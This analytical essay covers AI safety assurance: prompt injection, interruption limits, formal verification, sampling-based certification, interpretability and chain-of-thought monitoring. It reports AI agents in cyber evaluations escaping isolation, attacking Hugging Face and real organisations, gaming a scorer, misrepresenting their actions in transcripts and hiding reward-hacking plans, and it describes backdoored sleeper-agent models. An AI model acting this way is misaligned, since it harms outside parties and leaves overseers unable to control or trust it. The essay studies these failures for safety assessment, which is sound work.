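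An outsider can supply some of the context. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, discuss prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains text that an agent treats as a command. For example, a customer could include an instruction in a bug report for the refund agent to change something else. Many systems don't reliably separate the material they work on from the instructions they should follow. Agents that keep memory between sessions can store a false instruction and act on it weeks later.

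Lee and colleagues accept that older safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual drift, but say that AI changes where and when the uncertainty arises. They propose making claims conditional and continually renewing the evidence. This is a strong argument against approving an agent once and never reassessing it.

It is a weaker argument against limits themselves. An agent with no route to customer records can't leak them, whatever instructions a bug report contains, so the shop needs to list every route to the records rather than every reason an agent might misbehave. The list of routes is shorter, but the shop can still get it wrong.

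### Tying interruption to a ceiling on effects

Bounded AI proposes limits meant to work even if nobody slows AI development or learns in time how to make arbitrarily powerful systems safe. It calls for systems whose description is enough to show that using them won't cause unacceptable damage. The description has to cover how large the system's effects could become and whether people could interrupt them in time, both inside and outside the field where it works. The bounds should be stricter outside that field, because people usually have less control there.

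Under the proposal, the more damage a system could do, or the less certain people are about how much, the stronger the evidence must be that they can stop it. A low limit on a system's effects also makes it easier to stop, because operators have time to notice a problem if the system can't do much harm quickly or get around them.

The connection resembles the car's stopping distance. If an agent can do at most *r* dollars of damage an hour, and people need *T* hours to notice and stop it, the damage stays below a ceiling *H* as long as

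rT ≤ H

Suppose the shop later lets its agent pay refunds directly, up to $500 an hour, and staff check the accounts once a day. A fault could cost $12,000 before anyone stops it. If the shop can afford to lose only $6,000, it must either halve the hourly limit or check twice a day. This calculation assumes that damage builds up steadily and ends when the agent stops. That is reasonable for refunds but not for stolen data, because whoever has a copy can keep using it.

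The harder part of the proposal is limiting the system's own abilities, so that it is very good in one field but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. Supporters cite AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Language models early in 2025 gave them some hope, because a model could answer expert questions and still play noughts and crosses badly. But Ren and colleagues' results suggest that models' general abilities tend to rise together. That may be partly because developers train these models for a wide range of tasks, and a model trained for one field might not become good at others.

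Software is hard to fence off in this way, because an agent that can find a security flaw to repair it can usually find one to exploit. The proposal treats fields where useful and dangerous abilities can be hard to separate as high-risk. For many of these fields, its practical advice comes close to using a less general system. That suits protein research, but it doesn't help a bank that wants an agent because it can do many kinds of work. The bank can still restrict the whole system, for example by removing tools or adding a monitor, as long as the model can't get around those restrictions.

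### Errors that people can live with

Kasneci and Kasneci expect errors and want them to stay "visible, contestable, containable, and recoverable". For the refund agent, a deleted test is visible if the record of changes shows it and somebody reads the record. It is contestable if a reviewer who doubts the repair has the time, evidence and authority to reject it. The shop can contain a bad change by trying it on a few customers first, and recover by restoring yesterday's version and correcting the payments.

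To achieve this, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend having the model propose actions and other software decide whether to allow them. That software refuses an action if it can't identify where an instruction came from. Low-risk actions, such as running a test, can go ahead automatically. A person confirms medium-risk actions after seeing the evidence, and high-risk actions need an independent check. The shop might treat publishing a repair as medium-risk and raising the maximum refund as high-risk.

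Many of these controls rely on a person for the final check, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn of "fictional human oversight", where a reviewer is formally assigned but can't exercise independent judgement. If the agent proposes 60 changes a day and the reviewer has six hours, she has six minutes for each change. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest setting a minimum review time and planting errors to see how many reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors provides some protection, but the shop shouldn't treat her approval as proof that a change is safe.

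Their article is a perspective piece with no new measurements, so it doesn't show how much harm these controls prevent. The controls do partly address the problem of vague rules. The shop can't write an exact rule against deception, but it can limit what is done in response to a report before someone checks it. Visibility is the weakest of the four properties here, since a deceptive agent would mislead people about what it had done.

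### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out hacking tasks, to decide what safeguards they needed. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and to prevent agents working on separate tasks from communicating.

Both limits failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

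METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They expected it to check whether they had found each answer in the intended way, and they tried to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but took part anyway, though some other agents refused to join.

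The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of it into a public dataset. The agents later took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

People were slow to interrupt the agents. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July. Activity had already dropped sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. In late May, some OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging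 Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

Of the four properties, containment failed most plainly. The errors were visible only in that records existed, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated in places misrepresented what the agent had done. Recovery was partial, because OpenAI could rebuild its systems but could not make copied data private again. Bounded AI depends on people noticing damage before it becomes unacceptable, but more than a week passed between the start of the attack and the alert.

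OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also paused some training and is teaching its models to stop when a task is impossible. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* indicates how much compute the monitoring requires.

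The independent evidence covers only part of what happened. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they call these agents often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives a formal starting date of 26 June but says that nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. Outsiders must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and the later compromise of its systems.

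### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

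In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then entered more of that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted when it published its account had not noticed anything.

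The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic sees this as a hint that more advanced models respond better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

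Anthropic found the breaches in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The rate is low, but a company that tests its models hundreds of thousands of times can expect more breaches. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and planned continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic later paused some training and reorganised.

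### Bad limits, or too much reliance on them?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout takes a similar view of both companies' incidents, arguing that instructions described one boundary while the technology enforced another. On this view, people should build better limits and check them.

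Anthropic's case fits this reading well. There was no working block on internet access, so nobody learned whether one would have held. Still, the three models responded differently, which suggests that a model's behaviour can affect how much damage follows from a missing limit.

Part of OpenAI's case fits too. OpenAI had software that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened. Still, a working alarm and someone with authority to act on it would probably have prevented much of the harm.

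The rest is harder to blame on carelessness. OpenAI had tested its isolation, but the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws. After the security problem on 5 July, staff closed one way out and rebuilt the affected service, but the agents were out again by 8 July.

The arithmetic of guards also changes when the system looks for gaps. In the drone example, the guard failed once in 10,000 attempts, and the AI tested it only when it happened to stray. Suppose instead that 1,200 agents each try 50 ways out. They make 60,000 attempts, so at the same failure rate they can expect to succeed about six times. The chance that every attempt fails is

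(1 − 0.0001)^60,000 ≈ 0.25%

These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent. But agents that share what they learn need only one success, so the failure rate for a single agent working alone would greatly understate the danger.

An agent would find it much harder to escape from a machine with no outside connections. But such a machine would be of little use to a company that wants an agent to install software, read documents or deal with customers, and each connection added is a possible way out. A narrow system can be confined tightly because it needs few connections. Engineers may be able to prove that a simple guard has no faults, but proving this for all the ordinary software an agent touches is a far larger job.

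The incidents are weak evidence of how often agents break their limits in ordinary work, because both companies had switched off safeguards that they use in their products and had told the models to break into something. A bank's loan agent works under neither condition. AISI's simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, also involved hacking tasks.

The evidence supports strict limits, but not relying on them alone once a model can find flaws that their builders missed. OpenAI's own response is consistent with this, since it has tightened its requirements for models' behaviour throughout development as well as their isolation. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, calls in the Hindustan Times for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it".

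The online shop is in an easier position, as long as its agent is not much better at finding holes in software than the people who set its limits. If the supplier replaces the model with one that is much better, the same five rules protect the shop less.

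## Can a system be shown safe without understanding it?

When the shop's supplier sends a new model, the shop would like some assurance about the model itself, preferably without learning how it works. Researchers have tried to provide this with mathematical proofs, statistical bounds on how often a system fails, and proofs that also cover the system's surroundings.

### Proving a property for every input

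A proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once, while a test checks only one. Guy Katz and colleagues published the best-known early proofs about a practical neural network in *Reluplex* (2017). They studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used small neural networks to choose its advice. A safety property might be that a network never advises "carry on" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

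The method relies on the simple arithmetic inside the network. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a total *z*. It passes *z* on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

As long as *z* stays on one side of zero, the neuron's output is a linear function of its inputs, and engineers have long had fast software for linear problems. But *z* may be on either side, which makes the problem harder.

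Take a toy network with one input *x* between 0 and 1, two neurons *a* and *b*, and an output *y*:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

y = a + b

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. The total inside *b* is never negative in this range, so *b* equals 1 − x. The total inside *a* changes sign at x = 0.5, which gives two cases. Below 0.5, *a* is zero and y = 1 − x, which is at most 1. Above 0.5, y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds for every input. The engineer needed the network's weights to prove this, but didn't need to know what the network does or why training produced them.

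Only *a* needed two cases here, but at worst every neuron doubles the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on the approach.

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases by delaying the choice between them. It first solves the straight-line part of the problem, temporarily allowing mismatches between a neuron's input and output. It then tries to repair the mismatches, and splits a neuron into two cases only if the repairs don't work. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), which builds on the program, Reluplex can often ignore many of the neurons' constraints. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

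The problem is NP-complete, so there is still no known method that stays fast on every network as networks grow. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. That figure can only be rough, because the difficulty also depends on the property being checked. A property that covers a narrow range of inputs is easier to check because more neurons, like *b*, need no splitting.

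Researchers still compete to extend the limit. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams entered and that the competition had 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The organisers held a seventh competition in Lisbon in 2026. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. But Bengio and colleagues report that nobody can currently scale such proofs to large models.

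A faster program would not be enough to show that a language model is safe. The toy network's property can be written as an inequality, but nobody has a formula for whether a report deceives its reader.

### Bounding the failure rate by sampling

Levy and Perl propose a method that gives up certainty but works on large networks and doesn't require their weights. They start by noting that the EU's AI Act and the main American risk framework call for developers to manage risk but give neither a number for acceptable risk nor a way to check that a system stays below it.

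In Levy and Perl's first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the input domain, ε, which is the range of variations the system must cope with, such as glare or sensor noise. They compare δ to a speed limit, which also reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate. Like Habli, they don't think engineers can settle this alone.

The second stage is technical. It starts with a picture that a car's network correctly identifies as a pedestrian. A method called RoMA makes many copies of the picture, each altered within the permitted range. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them and tests again. From the fitted curve, it calculates how often the network would choose a wrong answer.

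A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of pedestrian pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The network gets its certificate only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ. After an update, an inspector can rerun the test without seeing inside the new version.

The best evidence for RoMA comes from an earlier study that compared it with exact counts on 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. Its estimates were less than 1% off and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and reached its 24-hour limit on slightly larger networks. The same researchers tried RoMA on language models, with random typing errors in the input. The scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, so the guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close, for example 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%.

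This accuracy is impressive but far too coarse for Levy and Perl's main example, an emergency braking system. They hold it to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. An error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as one in a billion.

The bell curve is the weak point. Suppose RoMA makes 1,000 altered copies of a picture, the highest wrong confidence averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a wrong answer wins at 0.50. That is six standard deviations above the average, which on a normal curve happens about once in a billion times. But suppose also that one alteration in 10,000, perhaps a reflection across the pedestrian's head, makes the network fail completely. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 copies contains it:

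(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

The estimate would then be 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to a false certificate.

The margin for sampling error causes a different problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution. For a margin no wider than δ, with 99% confidence, the required number of pictures is

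n = ln(100)/(2δ²)

Counting failures directly, as with robotaxi miles, would take far fewer, provided that the network made no mistakes at all.

| Failure rate to certify | Pictures needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Pictures needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,600 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 billion |

At a million pictures a second, testing the largest number of pictures in the table would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl accept that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and suggest that conformal prediction might help where scores aren't normally distributed. But aircraft makers reach one in a billion by studying the design rather than by sampling, and this method is meant to replace that study. The certificate looks much more practical for modest limits, such as one error in 100 or 1,000, where people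 can tolerate occasional failures or a guard can catch them.

The braking example is a walk-through, with no measured results. It does show how an authority could divide up a risk budget among conditions. If condition *i* occurs for a fraction ωᵢ of the driving time and the system then fails with probability Pᵢ, the requirement is

Σ ωᵢPᵢ ≤ δ

Suppose a driving system is allowed 1 failure per billion hours. Glare is present 2% of the time and causes failures at a rate of 10 per billion hours while it lasts. A scratched lens affects 0.1% of driving, with a rate of 200 per billion hours, and ordinary sensor noise is always present, with a rate of 0.5. The overall rate is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9 failures per billion hours, so the system passes. Yet anyone who meets a car with a scratched lens faces 200 times the permitted risk. An authority that cared about this would need a separate limit for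 each condition.

Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attacks. RoMA treats alterations as random accidents, but an attacker would search for the one in 10,000 that works. Levy and Perl cite a finding that small changes in a prompt's wording or layout make leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

The certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen domain. Levy and Perl want a monitor to detect when conditions leave that domain and start a fallback. A visibility sensor might be enough to detect fog, but the monitor would need the kind of detector that often fails to recognize objects absent from the network's training data.

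### Adding a model of the world

A proof about ACAS Xu covers the network's advice, and Levy and Perl's certificate covers how often a network mislabels a picture. Neither shows whether two aircraft will collide or a car will stop in time. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for guarantees about these physical outcomes.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) proposes equipping an AI system with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Other people can audit the result, and if they trust all three components, they don't need to know how the AI arrived at its plans.

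Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone could ever justify the same confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing also relies on later inputs resembling the test cases, but using powerful AI may itself create new situations.

AI has been compared with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a better theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, but also for understanding, because the engineers learned how bridges carry loads.

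The car that brakes for an obstacle shows how the components fit together. The world model contains the car's braking rate and delay, and the specification is that the car stops at least 10 m short of the obstacle. A verifier can prove that the car meets the specification if it starts to brake 60 m away. The proof is correct, but it assumes a dry road, and on a wet road the car will still hit the obstacle.

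Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to err on the side of caution where it can. If the model allowed for wet roads too, the verifier would reject the plan to brake at 60 m. This works for a known unknown such as rain. For a danger that nobody thought of, the guarantee is limited by the chance that the model is wrong:

P(violation) ≤ P(violation if the model is right) + P(model is wrong)

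If a verifier reduces the first term to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the combined bound is still about 1%, and better proofs wouldn't meaningfully lower it.

The main objection to the approach is that nobody has a reliable mathematical model of most of the things that general-purpose systems affect. To verify an agent that answers customers' emails, someone would have to model how customers respond. The specification is also difficult to write. Dalrymple and colleagues would like to guarantee that an AI never takes an action that could plausibly harm a person, but they admit that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally.

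Goodhart's law strengthens the objection. The more plans an AI searches through, the more likely it is to find one that scores well by taking a shortcut the world model wrongly treats as harmless.

One reply is that testing also depends on assumptions about the world, which testers often leave unstated. If a world model is written down, other people can spot the assumption that the road is dry before the car reaches a wet one. Developers can also use several models or specifications at once, and define harm for one setting instead of for all of life. These are good reasons to use a world model for a car, a drone or a chemical plant, where the physics is well known, but they don't give developers a world model for the email agent. The approach also requires people to understand a great deal about the AI's surroundings, though not about the AI itself.

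### What looking inside adds

None of these methods can show that a language model has no hidden tendency to deceive, and Amodei's argument for looking inside models is strongest on this point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to do this. Researchers in the field identify computations inside a model and often alter them to see whether its behaviour changes. Many of them assume that such understanding makes AI safer, but Barez and colleagues call that assumption "largely untested".

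They think people need to understand a model to find aims that its outputs conceal, explain how a behaviour arises, confirm that it lacks some ability, and support guarantees about untested inputs. They leave open whether understanding would still be necessary if safety could be guaranteed another way. In the near term, they expect it to remain indispensable for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

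In a 2024 paper, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed the flaws. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training on examples designed to provoke it often taught the models to hide it better. MacDiarmid and colleagues then predicted whether the hidden behaviour would occur, with an AUROC above 99%, using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity.

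This is good evidence that a model's internals can contain signs of danger that don't show in its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of deception nobody planted, which might leave a less distinct trace.

Newer evidence is less encouraging. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents investigated other models. Current tools for reading a model's internals gave the agents no clear advantage over studying its behaviour alone.

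Coverage is a more basic problem. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. Suppose the team initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had one, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it. The chance that it lies in the unexamined part is

(0.1 × 0.7)/(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%

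A clean result therefore lowers the team's suspicion only from 10% to about 7%. One of the main reasons to look inside a system is to confirm that something is absent, which is the task an incomplete inspection does worst.

Researchers can also misunderstand what they find. Between 2023 and 2025, three teams in turn explained how neural networks had learned a class of algebraic operations. The second team argued that the first explanation was incomplete, and the third showed that both explanations were incomplete. Language models are much harder to explain than these networks, so many researchers study a simplified copy, but a mechanism that is missing from the copy may still exist in the original. Making one kind of copy for a model with nine billion parameters can also take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips.

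Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He did not expect interpretability or behavioural tests to become reliable enough to show that a very capable system isn't deceptive. He recommended using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

On present evidence, inspecting a model's internal mechanisms seems more useful for finding problems than for showing that the model is safe. If an inspector finds a mechanism for deception and shows that altering it changes the model's behaviour, the developer has a strong reason to delay release, but the developer learns much less if the inspector finds nothing.

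### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people can read this text far more easily than a model's internal activity. OpenAI's new safeguards rely partly on monitoring this written reasoning. Bengio and colleagues describe such monitoring as an effective way to find flaws in how models reason, but warn that it can be unreliable.

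The reasoning a model writes out need not match the computation that produces its answer. Training can also change what the model writes without changing what it does. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a model that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning before exploiting flaws in how its programming work was scored. When the developer trained the model to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them instead of giving them up.

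This evidence can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. A company that has checked its monitor on an older model therefore has to check it again on each new one.

### Proofs about the software around a model

In mature safety-critical industries, engineers often have to meet a numerical reliability target. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) describes methods for quantifying safety as neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems. So nobody can currently show that a general-purpose model is safe by this numerical standard, whether or not they try to understand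 the model.

The Singapore document does suggest some more manageable targets, including the code that an AI writes and the software that contains it. The online shop's agent, for example, repairs code that pays refunds. If *P* is what a customer paid for an order, *R* is the total already refunded and *r* is the next refund, the shop could require the code to satisfy

R + r ≤ P

A proof would cover every possible series of requests, including ones that could cause double refunds a reviewer might miss. It would hold regardless of what the agent was trying to do when it wrote the code. The agent could write the proof itself, because a small conventional program can check it.

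The shop would still depend on its specification and records. Code that pays the right amount to the wrong customer satisfies the inequality, and so does code that refunds an order twice because a database failed to record the first payment. The proof also doesn't protect against the agent giving a misleading report about some other part of its work.

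## How each conception changes the evaluation of one system

A proof that the shop's code never refunds too much would satisfy an evaluator who only checks whether a limit holds. A second evaluator might ask how many customers get the right refund, and a third might ask why the agent wrote the code as it did. All three can accept the proof and still disagree about whether the agent is safe, because they test different things and have different rules for passing.

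| Conception | Question asked | Thing tested | Evidence | Pass rule | What an evaluator may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation within set limits | Does the system stay inside its limits, and what happens when it reaches one? | The limits, the monitor and the fallback | Hazard analysis, tests in each permitted condition, proofs about the guard | The system meets its standard in every permitted condition, and the fallback handles the rest | Harm to people the system could have helped, and hazards nobody listed |
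| Good performance | Does the system do less harm than the alternative? | Its results in use or on typical cases | Error and accident rates for the system and for whatever it replaces | Total harm is lower than with the alternative | Small groups, rare disasters and changes in the mix of cases |
| Understanding | Do people know why the system produces its outputs? | Its mechanism, and people's predictions about it | Inspection of its internals, and tests that remove a suspected cue | People can predict untested cases, and no irrelevant cue matters | Faults in the system's surroundings, and the cost of waiting for an explanation |

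### An invented example: reading scans for cancer

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether an AI should read its cancer-screening scans. The numbers in this example are invented. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, the hospital's human readers miss 100, and their 10% miss rate is the same on every scanner. The AI misses 80. It misses 30 of the 950 patients scanned on machines like those in its training data, and all 50 patients scanned on a new machine whose images have a different contrast. The AI and the human readers raise the same number of false alarms.

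Judged on performance, the AI passes because it misses 20 fewer cancers than the readers. A real trial would need more patients to establish this, because with 1,000 cancers in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 13. The result also depends on how many patients use each scanner. If the hospital bought more of the new machines, so that they scanned 71 of every 1,000 cancers, the AI would miss slightly more cancers than the readers and fail with the same software.

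An evaluator who judges by limits would require the AI to do at least as well as the readers on every scanner in its operating domain. The AI fails this test until the hospital excludes the new scanner and sends its scans to the readers, who miss 5 of the 50 cancers. The AI still misses 30 on the other machines, so the total missed falls to 35. Image files normally record which machine made them, so ordinary software can enforce the exclusion.

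An evaluator who judges by results would also prefer 35 missed cancers to 80. But they would have to break down the results by scanner to find the arrangement that misses only 35, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more. An evaluator who judges by limits would have kept the AI off an untested scanner from the first day.

Her caution might have been unnecessary, because the AI might have worked as well on the new scanner as on the others. In that case it would miss between one and two of those 50 cancers, and excluding the scanner would lead to about 3.4 more missed cancers per 1,000. If the AI failed completely on the new scanner, excluding it would prevent 45 misses per 1,000. If these are the only two possibilities, exclusion is the better choice unless she is more than about 93% sure that the AI will work.

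The exclusion need not be permanent. If a retrained AI still missed 10% of cancers on the new scanner, it would have less than a 5% chance of finding 29 cancers in a row. Finding 29 in a row would therefore be reasonable evidence that it does better than the readers do on that scanner.

Some changes leave no record in the image file, such as a repair that slightly alters a scanner's pictures. The hospital would then need a detector to recognise unfamiliar images and hand them to the readers. If the detector hands over a share *d* of the new-scanner cases, the number of missed cancers is

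30 + 50(1 − d) + 5d = 80 − 45d

The hospital misses an average of 39.5 cancers if *d* = 0.9 and 62 if *d* = 0.4. Given Li and colleagues' results, the hospital shouldn't assume that *d* is 0.9.

The formula assumes that the detector never sends the readers an ordinary scan. If it sent them 5% of the ordinary scans, they would miss about three more cancers than the AI would have, raising the total missed from 39.5 to 42.75. The extra work for the readers might matter more. If one scan in 150 shows a cancer, there would be 150,000 scans for 1,000 cancers, and the detector would send the readers about 7,100 ordinary ones by mistake.

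Limits can also be too tight. Suppose a cautious hospital lets the AI read only half of the scans from known scanners, even though it does equally well on the other half. The AI misses 15 of the 475 cancers in the scans it reads, and the readers miss 52.5 of the remaining 525.

| Arrangement | Missed by the AI | Missed by readers | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers read every scan | 0 | 100 | 100 |
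| AI reads every scan | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| AI reads half of the known-scanner scans | 15 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| A detector hands over 90% of new-scanner scans | 35 | 4.5 | 39.5 |
| AI reads only scans from known scanners | 30 | 5 | 35 |

The tighter limit is equally effective at keeping the AI from being used with the new scanner, but it results in 32.5 more missed cancers in total than excluding that scanner alone. An evaluator who counted only the AI's own errors would wrongly judge the tighter limit safer, because it reduces the AI's misses from 30 to 15.

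### When the AI relies on the wrong cue

An AI can stay within the scanner limit and still fail an evaluation based on understanding. Suppose the hospital has a clinic for patients who have already found a lump, and its staff put a small marker on their scans. These patients are more likely to have cancer, so the AI has learned to treat the marker as a sign of disease. Without the marker, it would miss 200 of the cancers it now finds on known scanners.

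While the clinic keeps using the marker, the hospital misses 35 cancers. If the clinic stops, the hospital misses 235, more than twice as many as the readers would. Nothing in the earlier results would have indicated this increase, and the AI is permitted to read scans from all of these scanners.

An evaluator who suspected the markers could discover the problem by covering them and running the AI again. Otherwise, inspecting the AI's internals might help. Once she knew the cause, the hospital could remove the markers from every image and have the supplier retrain the AI, which would be better than asking the clinic never to change its labels.

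But if the hospital insists on an explanation, its readers will miss 100 cancers per 1,000 instead of 35 while it waits. The hospital could instead use a simpler model, but Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, warns that making a system's internal interactions fully explicit can be expensive and can reduce its flexibility, which may hurt its performance.

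Suppose a simpler, explainable model would lead to 65 missed cancers, with readers still handling the new scanner. The opaque model would lead to 35, or to 235 if a hidden cue stops working. The simpler model leads to fewer missed cancers on average if the chance of that failure is above 15%, since 35 + 0.15 × 200 = 65. The evaluators' disagreement therefore depends partly on how likely the failure is, which is hard to estimate for a model nobody understands.

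### Which harms count and how much is acceptable

The example so far has counted only missed cancers. Suppose that using the AI on known scanners also meant calling back 1,000 more healthy patients for further tests. Accepting 1,000 needless recalls to avoid 65 missed cancers makes sense only if the hospital considers a missed cancer at least 15 times as bad as a needless recall. Most people probably would. With 20,000 extra recalls, the hospital would have to consider it over 300 times as bad, and reasonable people might disagree about that. More scans would make the counts more precise, but the hospital would still have to judge how much worse a missed cancer is.

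The acceptable level of risk is also a choice. A hospital that allows any reader, human or AI, to miss at most 5% of cancers would approve the AI on known scanners, where it misses about 3%, but would have to dismiss its own staff, who miss 10%. If it instead set a 2% limit for AI only, it would reject the AI and send every scan to those staff. A strict standard for AI can therefore increase harm if the fallback is worse.

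Habli regards acceptable risk as a social question and wants the people affected to hear about psychological, moral and legal risks as well as physical ones, so that they can weigh the trade-offs. In the example, patients who use the new scanner have the most to lose from a decision based on the average. If the hospital consults only its other patients, it may hear no objection.

Governments differ on which harms matter. According to Levy and Perl, China's rules classify AI mainly by how much it can influence political discussion, while the European rules put more weight on individual rights. A system that misreads scans could therefore rank as riskier than one that spreads political rumours under one set of rules and less risky under the other.

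For the most capable general-purpose models, companies make many of these choices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the companies' policies as intended to keep risk at "an acceptable level". In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the gravest risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since August 2026, so this definition may change.

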